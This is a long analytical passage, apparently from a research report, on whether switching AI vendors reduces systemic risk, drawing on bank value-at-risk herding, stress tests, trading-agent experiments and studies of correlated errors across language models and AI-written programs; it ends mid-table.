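Customers also reward vendors only for safety they can see and care about. A bank can check whether a model leaks its clients' data and has good reason to switch if it does. It has less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, and it may never learn that its model shares a rare fault with every other bank's. Easy switching therefore probably encourages vendors to spend more on problems like data leaks than on harm to strangers or shared faults, though this is inferred from incentives and not from data on vendors' budgets.

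*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each AI company gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the catastrophic risk its speed creates. Adding companies makes each one race harder. Gan starts from a scenario in which three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Under a common speed rule, they would take 69 months.

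The risk figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, but they are still useful for comparing policies. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when the three companies race. Requiring each company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers it to about 54%, while the common speed rule lowers it to about 4%. The model doesn't include customers' choices, so it is relevant to switching only if easy switching helps more companies stay in the race. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

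## Herding among banks that shared risk models

Firms that choose the same model may also herd, which means making the same move at the same time because they use similar information, rules or models. Banks faced a similar problem after adopting value-at-risk (VaR) in the 1990s as their standard measure of possible trading losses. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) reports that the share of sampled banks and securities firms disclosing VaR figures rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001.

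Regulators encouraged the change by letting banks, from January 1998, use their own VaR models to set the capital they held against trading losses. In practice, this meant holding less than under the standard method. Each bank built its own model, but all had to use the same basic settings, including a 99% confidence level and about a year of past prices. Critics feared that banks with the same kind of limit would all have to sell in a crisis.

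### How a limit can force banks to sell together

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of shares with a volatility of 1% a day, meaning that daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeds 2.33 times the volatility on only one day in 100. The bank's one-day 99% VaR is therefore 2.33 × 1% × $1 billion, or $23.3 million. Suppose this is also the highest VaR the bank allows. The most it can hold is then

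limit / (2.33 × volatility)

so if the estimated volatility doubles, the bank must halve its position. When bad news raises the estimate to 2%, the bank has to sell $500 million of shares, even if its traders think they are cheap.

In a large market, one bank could probably do this without moving the price much. But if twenty banks hold the same shares under the same limit, $10 billion comes up for sale at once. The price falls, the larger daily moves raise estimated volatility again, and the banks must sell more. The loop might go like this:

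| | Estimated volatility | Most each bank can hold | Each bank sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1% | $1,000 million | nothing |
| After the news | 2% | $500 million | $500 million |
| After the first sales | 2.5% | $400 million | $100 million |
| After the second sales | 2.6% | $385 million | $15 million |

Falling prices also reduce a bank's capital. If a bank sets its limit as a share of capital, and capital drops by 10% while volatility doubles, the bank can keep only 45% of its original position.

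In the table the selling soon dies away, but this depends on how much sales raise volatility. For small changes, a 1% rise in volatility makes the banks sell about 1% of their holdings. If those sales raise volatility by a further b%, the total rise over all rounds is 1 + b + b² + …, or 1/(1−b) percent. When b is 0.8, the total is 5%. If banks with this rule hold half as many shares, b falls to 0.4 and the total to about 1.7%. When b is 1 or more, the selling stops only when investors without such limits step in to buy.

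*Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (2017) simulated traders with VaR limits and found that these cycles were more likely when traders estimated volatility over a short period. Suppose a long run of 1% daily moves gives way to ten days of 3% moves. An estimate based on the last 20 days rises to 2.2%, and a bank at its limit must sell 55% of its position. An estimate based on the last 250 days rises to only 1.15%, and the bank must sell 13%.

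### The case that VaR makes crises worse

The argument became prominent after 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. Some observers blamed VaR limits for making banks sell into falling markets. In *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, Persaud (2000) argued that when investors already tend to herd, risk management that responds to market prices can destabilise markets.

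Persaud (2003), in *Liquidity Black Holes*, added that a market's size does not protect it. If thousands of traders use the same information in the same way, nobody is left to buy when they all want to sell, so two traders with opposite aims can make a better market.

Persaud tested this with weekly futures data on five currencies, three US government bonds and two share indexes, split into three periods from the early 1990s to 2002. Traders in a stable market buy after prices fall, but in what Persaud calls a liquidity black hole, they sell and there are almost no buyers. The currencies showed significant selling after falls, and buying after rises, in 14 of 15 tests. The bonds showed this pattern in none of their nine tests, and in two they showed significant buying after falls and selling after rises. This fits the argument, because currency trading was enormous but 12 banks did 75% of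 it, while bonds attracted a wider range of investors.

The test does not isolate VaR, because traders who follow price trends would produce the same pattern without any risk limits. Persaud also ranked the diversity of only three types of market, and these differ in many ways besides diversity.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) model the argument mathematically in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*. They compare the process to the wobble of London's Millennium Bridge, where a gust of wind moved the bridge slightly, pedestrians adjusted their footing at the same moment, and their steps pushed it further. In the model, financial institutions care only about profit but must keep their VaR below their capital. When losses shrink that capital, they sell as if they had suddenly become afraid of risk.

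The same limits can make markets calmer at other times. While institutions have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and prices are less volatile than the underlying news alone would make them. As their capital runs down, volatility climbs far above that level. Unrelated assets also start to fall together, because the same institutions are selling them. A long calm period is therefore weak evidence that a shared rule is safe.

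An earlier simulation by the same economists, *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004), compared markets with and without risk rules. With the rules, prices and liquidity were lower and volatility was higher, especially in crises. Both studies show that the loop can happen, but neither measures how much it contributed to a real crisis.

### Whether banks really traded alike

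The loop requires banks to start with similar positions, since otherwise some banks could be buying what others are selling. Banks keep their positions secret, so Jorion looked for indirect signs of similarity in the quarterly reports of 11 large US banks. If their positions were alike, their trading revenues should rise and fall together, and so should the capital charges based on their VaR.

| Correlation between banks | Average of all 55 pairs | JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America |
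|---|---|---|
| Changes in risk charges, 1998–2003 | −0.033 | 0.302 |
| Trading revenue, 1995–2003 | 0.163 | 0.709 |

Jorion concludes that the data don't support the claim that banks' VaR systems added to volatility through similar positions. The average correlation between banks' trading revenues is low. But JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America, which held 69% of the group's trading assets, had highly correlated revenues. An average that weights every pair of banks equally can hide similarity between the banks that hold most of the assets.

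Quarterly figures could also miss a week-long burst of selling. An earlier study that Jorion cites found an average correlation of only 0.17 between six banks' daily revenues, but the figure doubled over five-day periods. Jorion had too little data to test whether correlations rose in extreme markets.

The third quarter of 1998 is the most relevant but hard to interpret. The banks' total risk charge rose by only 4.5%, which seems to count against the loop, but Jorion acknowledges that banks may have cut their positions while volatility rose. A bank at its VaR limit would do this. If volatility doubled, it would sell half its shares and its VaR would stay the same.

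The room banks had under their limits is better evidence against the loop. In the earlier study, four of the six banks reported average VaR of 1.6 to 3 times the loss they actually exceeded one day in 100. Trading risk also accounted for only about 2% of large banks' total capital requirements. A bank well within its limit doesn't have to sell when volatility rises, although individual traders may have had tighter limits. Jorion's results are therefore good evidence that most banks did not trade alike in normal times, but they provide little evidence about a crisis in which limits bind.

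*Bank capital shock propagation via syndicated interconnectedness* (Nirei, Caballero and Sushko, 2015), published by the Bank for International Settlements, simulates 82 banks that share large corporate loans. One bank arranges each loan and, on average, six others contribute. All the banks must keep within a 99% value-at-risk limit. If a bank loses capital, it may have to withdraw from some loans. The arranger must fill the gap with its own money, which pushes it closer to its limit, so it may withdraw from other banks' loans or cancel the one it arranged.

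When half the variation in capital losses was common to all banks, banks that did not share loans cancelled many of them only after a severe common loss, while banks that shared loans sometimes cancelled many after a mild one. In a network where every loan had the same number of participants, banks tended to cancel either no loans or more than half. The economists think cancellations on that scale may be less likely in the real network, where a few banks are highly connected and many have few links.

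The simulation was also run with a tighter VaR limit, 99.5% instead of 99%. Banks had to withdraw more often, but they had also taken less risk beforehand, and the two effects largely offset each other once a wave of withdrawals began. This counts in favour of VaR limits, because without them banks might enter a crisis with much larger positions. But every bank in the simulation used VaR, so it can't show whether a mixture of risk rules would have been safer.

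Regulators can also make banks more alike by giving them all the same test. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crisis, requires stress tests of whether banks have enough capital to survive a severe downturn. The first formal tests, in 2013, applied to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. In *United They Fall*, Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021) measured how closely pairs of bank shares moved together before and after those tests, excluding the effect of the overall stock market. The average correlation rose from 0.10–0.15 in 2009–2013 to about 0.40 by the end of 2019.

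Correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more among tested banks than among untested ones. This gap is much smaller than the overall rise, so the tests may explain only part of the rise. But after failing a test, banks became more like the other tested banks, which makes a causal effect more plausible. Gandhi and Purnanandam's explanation resembles teaching to the test, in that a bank gains by avoiding the risks in the regulators' scenario even if it takes on others instead. Tested banks did increase their exposure to a risk factor unrelated to those in the scenarios.

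Bräuning, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports a similar pattern in banks' loan portfolios. Stress-tested banks generally spread their lending over more industries and regions, but they all did so in similar ways, so the system as a whole became more concentrated. These findings don't mean that stress tests made banks less safe on balance, since the tests also check that banks hold enough capital.

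### Risk models that agreed until a crisis

Banks' VaR models were not identical. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, compared six common methods by applying them to the same assets on the same days and dividing the highest risk forecast by the lowest. A ratio of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the S&P 500 index of US shares, the results were:

| Period | Highest forecast divided by lowest |
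|---|---|
| Average, 1974–2012 | 1.76 |
| Peak in the 2001 recession | 2.02 |
| Peak in the 1998 crisis | 4.73 |
| Peak in the 2007–2009 recession | 6.74 |
| Peak in the 1987 crash | 9.52 |

No single method caused the disagreement. With any one of the six left out, it still peaked at 8.8 or higher in the 1987 crash and at 4.4 or higher in the 2007–2009 recession. No method was always the highest or lowest.

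The methods diverge because they weight past data differently. Suppose an index moves by 1% a day for four years and then falls 20% in one day. One bank estimates volatility from the last 1,000 days, weighted equally. Another gives the latest day a weight of 6% and earlier days progressively less. Before the crash both estimates are 1%, and no test on those four years could distinguish the methods. The day after, the first bank's estimate is about 1.2% and the second's is 5%.

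Danielsson and colleagues suggest that the usual way of choosing models contributes to the problem. These six methods became standard because they worked well outside crises, and people might have rejected any method that sharply disagreed with the others in normal times. Models can therefore pass the same tests when those tests include few conditions in which their results would differ.

A bank could make the same mistake when choosing a replacement foundation model. If it tests the model on loan agreements from prosperous years, few will contain emergency waivers or disputes over who gets paid first. Two models could give the same answers on nearly all of these agreements, then very different answers when many borrowers get into trouble. Matching answers in ordinary tests are poor evidence that models are interchangeable under stress, so a bank needs to test difficult conditions separately.

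Disagreement between models can make a swap risky for one bank, but it can also help the wider system by reducing herding. In the crash example, a bank at its VaR limit would have to sell 80% of its shares if it used the fast estimate, but only about 15% if it used the slow one. If equal numbers of banks used each, they would initially sell about 48% of their combined holdings, instead of the 80% they would sell if all used the fast estimate. Some herding would remain, because banks using either estimate would still have to sell.

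### Whether language models herd when they trade

Language models could herd by copying other traders or by reaching the same decision independently. Most laboratory experiments on herding test for copying. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get hints that the share is worth $100, and they buy. The third gets a hint that it is worth nothing. This cancels out one of the earlier hints, so the third trader should think there is a 70% chance that the share is worth $100.

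The third trader values the share at $70. If the price were still $50, the trader should ignore the bad hint and buy like the others. But if the price has risen to about $84 to reflect the first two hints, the trader should sell. Rational traders therefore herd less when prices already reflect what earlier traders knew.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve System economists Hansen and Lee (2025) ran classic herding experiments on language models to test whether AI would reduce the influence of instinct and emotion on investors. The models made more rational decisions than financial professionals and herded less, relying mostly on their own information. But when told to maximise profit, they could herd if that was the best strategy, and they showed some human biases.

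This result is mildly reassuring about copying, but it is much weaker evidence about traders who share a model. In the experiments, each trader receives a private hint. In a real market, thousands of AI agents might read the same news with the same instructions and all sell without reacting to each other. Liu, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of the study, also points out that generative AI could increase or reduce herding, and that it could either improve or harm stability.

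Other experiments give more reason for concern. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language models that trade, describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, agents with similar prompts behaved in correlated ways. The Fin-Bias study found that models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their input. A widely read rating could therefore move many agents at once, even if their models came from different vendors.

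*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put language models into a type of experimental market that economists have long used to study bubbles among people. The models predicted that recent price movements would continue, which can feed a bubble or a crash. They also showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning investments and keep losing ones. Reluctance to sell at a loss could slow a crash, so the two biases may partly offset each other.

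The evidence on mixing vendors is limited and inconsistent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that changing the underlying model in an experiment called StockAgent changed how the simulated market behaved, which suggests that a mixture of models could add some variety. But in Zhang's trading system, models from three vendors nearly always recommended buying, so mixing them added almost no variety. Neither study directly compared a same-model group with a mixed one. To do that, researchers would need to run the same market with each group, keep the news and instructions fixed, and count how often the agents sold together.

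Results from real markets would be even more convincing. Economists already have methods for measuring herding from trading records, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that none of the studies it reviewed had applied them to AI agents trading live.

The Bank of England is also working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and amplify a crisis. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the work in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter of 1 April to a parliamentary committee. The work could also explore whether giving the agents different objectives, which take account of public policy, would prevent such behaviour. The letter gives no results. It says that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but that the risk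 could grow quickly.

The committee had asked for stress tests specific to AI, and Breeden agrees that stress testing is useful. But the experience of US banks suggests that if every firm prepares its AI systems for one published scenario, the systems may become more alike in how they handle it and share weaknesses elsewhere. Varying the scenarios and keeping some secret might reduce this problem.

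### What carries over from VaR

The danger from common rules and triggers carries over most directly from banks to AI. Suppose 50 funds let language models trade, and each fund tells its model to sell everything if losses reach 5%. Switching to another vendor's model doesn't change that instruction, so funds with similar holdings still sell together. Varying the rule would protect them more than varying the model. Persaud similarly urged bank regulators to adopt "high and diverse standards" instead of common ones.

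Sharing a tool does not guarantee herding, however. Two banks with the same VaR formula sell the same assets only if they hold similar ones. Two funds with the same foundation model may trade differently if they give it different goals and data. Funds that share a model can differ more than banks that share a VaR limit, because a bank that exceeds its limit must cut its risk whatever its traders believe. But funds can differ much less if they buy the same ready-made trading agent and keep its default settings.

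Price feedback matters less for many other uses of AI. If 100 banks use a model that misreads the same clause in loan agreements, their losses add up, but one bank's mistake doesn't make the next bank's model more likely to misread it. A price feedback loop could still start later if the loans go bad and the banks all try to sell them, but the AI models would not be involved in the selling.

Feedback among banks can occur without price changes. In Nirei and colleagues' simulation, banks spread trouble by leaving their partners to fill a gap. A shared AI model could cause a similar chain reaction if one firm's response makes other firms more likely to respond in the same way. This is usually not true of a model that reviews contracts, but it may well be true of one that trades or withdraws credit.

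## Whether models from different vendors make the same mistakes

A firm that changes vendors escapes its old model's mistakes only if the new model doesn't make them too. Researchers have tested how often models share mistakes on exam questions, job applications, forecasts and computer programs. In most of these tests, models from different vendors shared mistakes much more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models being alike and how much from some questions being harder than others.

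### Measuring shared mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two independent models that are each 90% accurate. By chance alone, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on another 1%.

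A measure called error consistency corrects for this. It counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and compares this with what independent models of the same accuracy would do:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models that are each 90% accurate match in this sense on 90% of questions, k is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. If each model is right only half the time, the expected match rate is 50%, so matching on 90% of questions gives a k of 0.8. When two models fail equally often, k equals the correlation ρ in the joint-failure formula.

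Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, even if they differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

This second measure, agreement on wrong answers, shows whether comparing two models would reveal a mistake, but not how often both are wrong. Two models could both fail on only one question in a thousand and still give the same wrong answer each time they do. A firm therefore can't use this measure as the ρ in the joint-failure formula.

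### Results from exam questions

Kim and colleagues used models' published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers models that anyone can download, while Stanford's HELM includes many commercial ones. The last two rows of the table give the change in agreement associated with each factor when the others stay the same.

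| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement on wrong answers expected by chance | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Average agreement on wrong answers | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |
| Both models from the same company | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.05 | +0.14 |

Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options instead of four.

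When two models of average accuracy both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. Accuracy had a much larger effect than vendor, with more accurate models agreeing more often on wrong answers. A firm that leaves one leading vendor will usually choose another accurate model, which is the kind most likely to give the same wrong answers.

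Models from different vendors can also make almost identical mistakes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, so they differed on only about four. By comparison, two Llama models from Meta, one of them built on the other's language model, agreed on 97% of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement directly linking the Google and Writer models. A bank that used one of them to back up the other would have had almost no protection against wrong answers.

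### When one model grades another

Many firms use one model to check another's work, and shared mistakes make the checker overrate the other model's accuracy. Suppose the checker answers 80% of questions correctly, the other model answers 60% correctly, and the checker accepts any answer that matches its own. Both are right on 56% of questions and both are wrong on 16%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of their joint errors, the checker wrongly accepts answers to 9.6% of all questions. Adding the 56% it rightly accepts, it scores the other model at 65.6%, when the true figure is 60%.

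Kim and colleagues graded models using the answers of each vendor's most accurate model as the answer key. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same vendor. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested nine checkers, without an answer key, on written answers from 39 models. One checker, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

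The checkers also favoured similar models from other vendors. Among equally accurate models, those more similar to the checker got higher scores, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the checker. Using another vendor's model as the checker is therefore not enough to remove the bias. A firm also needs a sample of answers marked by people to measure how lenient the checker is with each model.

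### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés against real job descriptions, then simulated firms that used the ratings to choose whom to interview. Each firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none, which is roughly the share expected if only five or six firms chose at random.

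Random choice is an odd standard for hiring, though, since some applicants are a poor fit and every firm should reject them. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the other 75%. Using different models prevented most of these shared rejections. The simulation doesn't show how many of the 20% of applicants still rejected by every firm deserved an interview.

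In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, and the results largely matched Peng and Garg's predictions. Firms were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used the same model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five vendors. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

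Applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when all the firms used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model.

### Forecasts and the problem of a shared outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which rose slightly to 0.78 when Spiro left out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation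 among human forecasters.

The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. If two people independently picked random probabilities between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time, both forecasts would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, even though the two people had no information or bias in common. The models forecast better than this, so the comparison isn't exact, but a high correlation alone doesn't show that they share information or biases.

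The direction of the errors is better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so a firm that averaged their forecasts would still have overestimated it. At least some of the models' errors were probably avoidable, because the site's human forecasters as a group had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models.

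The résumé ratings have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues measured each model's error as its rating minus a human's rating, and found that the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If the human gave an unusual rating, all the models would seem to err in the same direction. The exam results don't depend on human ratings, but a mistake in an answer key could have the same effect.

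### Programs written from the same instructions

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption in 1986, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard cases.

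In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They made 69 attempts with combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

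Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong:

| Failures in a million inputs | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Voting removed the effects of one very bad program, but it couldn't remove a mistake that many programs shared. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them.

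The published counts suggest that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, 5,406 of the three-program groups contain at least two of these 18, and those groups account for nearly all the failures that remained after voting. Programs that failed on the same inputs came from different agent systems and were written in different languages, so a firm could easily have chosen three that looked diverse but made the same mistake.

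The 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent had no failures. A firm that picked one of these would have done as well as the best voting groups and better than nearly a third of all the groups. But all 48 programs had passed the 200 tests, so the firm could not have known from those results which to pick. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

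In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems across five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and had groups of the rest vote. With five programs voting, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. This was only 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 0.95.

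Using different models did help. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. In groups of three, each of the 12 models gained more from combination with other models than with more copies of itself. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the wording of the instructions hardly helped.

The benefit of voting also depended on which models were combined. Groups of five programs drawn from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible gain, while one pair of weak models did slightly worse with voting than without it. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 on its own, compared with 0.97 for the best pair.

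Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that models can have the same underlying fault without failing on the same inputs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they relied on the overall size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. Two of a bank's models might likewise misread different guarantees because of the same fault in how they interpret guarantees, and the bank's test file would then make them look more independent than they are.

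### Whether better models are more alike

If models become more alike as they improve, using several vendors will offer less protection over time. Goel and colleagues looked for this trend in 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure resembles error consistency, but it counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that a model gives each option. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend on both leaderboards and in the résumé ratings.

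In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, by contrast, the strongest models shared the fewest failures with other models, apparently because they avoided simple faults that the weaker ones had in common. On one problem, for example, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a method that was too slow. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

The studies may conflict partly because Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. As a model improves at exams, it stops making careless errors, which could land on any option. The questions it still gets wrong may be mostly those with one especially tempting wrong answer. Faulty answer keys would add to the effect. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, two perfect models will both be marked wrong on exactly those questions, with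 the same answer each time. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their trend, but found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Even if better models make more similar mistakes, a firm may be safer with them because they fail less often. If each model's failure rate falls from 5% to 1% while the correlation between their failures rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance that both fail on a given case drops from 2.6% to 0.8%. But when one model fails, the other would also fail about four fifths of the time, up from about half, so a larger share of failures would affect customers of both vendors.

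### Allowing for hard questions

Models can fail together just because some cases are hard. Suppose one loan clause in ten is hard, and each of two models misreads half of the hard clauses and none of the easy ones. Each model then misreads 5% of all clauses. Even if their errors on the hard clauses are independent, both models misread a quarter of those clauses, or 2.5% of all clauses. That is ten times the 0.25% we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

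Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the leaderboard data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). They used a method from educational testing that assigns each question a difficulty and each model an ability, then uses these to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. Once they accounted for these predictions, the remaining correlation between models was much smaller than in the earlier studies, and slightly negative for some pairs. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and Raghavan worked with Kleinberg on the hiring model.

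This doesn't settle the matter, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will rate the questions in it as hard. When Jo and colleagues started with only OpenAI's models, those models seemed hardly correlated. Their similarity appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies. A blind spot shared by every vendor's models would stay hidden in the same way. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model can explain any pattern of shared errors as the result of hidden factors, with no correlation left over.

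The conclusion therefore differs between the two leaderboards. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, which suggests some real similarity. On HELM, the analysis could not distinguish independent models from models too alike for the method to detect their similarity.

In the example, the bank can expect both models to misread the same 2.5% of clauses whatever the reason, but the reason affects which remedy it should choose. If the clauses are hard for everyone, a lawyer may misread many of them too, and the bank might do better to ask borrowers for clearer wording. If they are hard only for the models, a lawyer will catch most of the mistakes. To find out, the bank could give lawyers a sample of the clauses that both models misread, mixed with others so that the lawyers don't know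 which are which.

### Evidence that models still differ

The main evidence against a full monoculture comes from *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), in which Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models, both open and state-of-the-art commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the instructions. They found that people were rarely turned down by every model with no recourse. They also found that the models were similar, and placed the evidence between monoculture and multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give people very different results.

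This is compatible with models sharing many errors, since a single dissenting model prevents a unanimous rejection. Suppose 45 of 50 models always agree, and the other five each independently approve a random half of applicants. Someone whom the 45 reject still has a 97% chance of approval from at least one model. But nobody applies to 50 banks, and if the same person applies to three that each picked one of the 50 models at random, the chance that all three reject them is about 86%.

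Kim and colleagues' simulation, in which 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm, doesn't contradict this result either. It had fewer models, and each firm could interview only a quarter of the applicants, so rejection by every firm was more likely from the start.

The two studies that varied the wording of instructions are harder to compare. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* found that rewording produced some variety even from a single model, while Nogueira and colleagues found almost no effect on shared failures. One plausible explanation is that slight rewording can change a borderline decision about a person but doesn't correct a misunderstanding of the task. Rewording would then make decisions less uniform but do little to stop several systems from making the same serious mistake.

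### How old the tested models are

Most of this evidence comes from models that leading vendors have since replaced several times.

| Study | Models tested | Recent models included | Approximate release of newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349, 71 and 20 in three datasets | Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini | 2024 |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 in the capability test | Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 | 2024 |
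| Spiro | 3 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 12 | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 |
| Ron and colleagues | 23 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 |

The largest comparisons use the oldest models, while the newest models were tested only on writing one program from a 1980s specification. Jo and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis uses the older leaderboard results. Other recent evidence, such as the Colombian law test and Zhang's trading record, is narrow. Zhang's error correlation also has the same shared-outcome problem as Spiro's.

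These results are enough to reject the assumption that models from different vendors fail independently, but they don't give a reliable correlation for the models a bank would choose between today. The bank can estimate one by running its candidates on the same test cases and comparing their mistakes on each one. Leaderboard operators could do this for everyone with little extra work, because they already have each model's answer to every question. Kim and colleagues urge them to track the correlations continuously.

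## Why separately built models share faults

Even if two vendors used different staff, data and methods, their models would probably fail together more often than they would by chance, because some cases are harder than others. Vendors also train on much of the same public text, and some models are trained on the outputs of others, which gives them more faults in common. Switching vendors removes only some of these causes.

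### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much difficulty matters when separate teams write software to the same specification. They imagine a large population of programmers who could do the job. For each input, θ (the Greek letter theta) is the share of them whose program would fail on it. If a customer picks two programmers at random and they work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

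P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected if the models failed independently. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

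The gap grows when difficulty varies more. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan clauses, and picks two models at random from builders who work independently:

| Type of clause | Clauses | θ | Errors by one model | Errors by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 1 |
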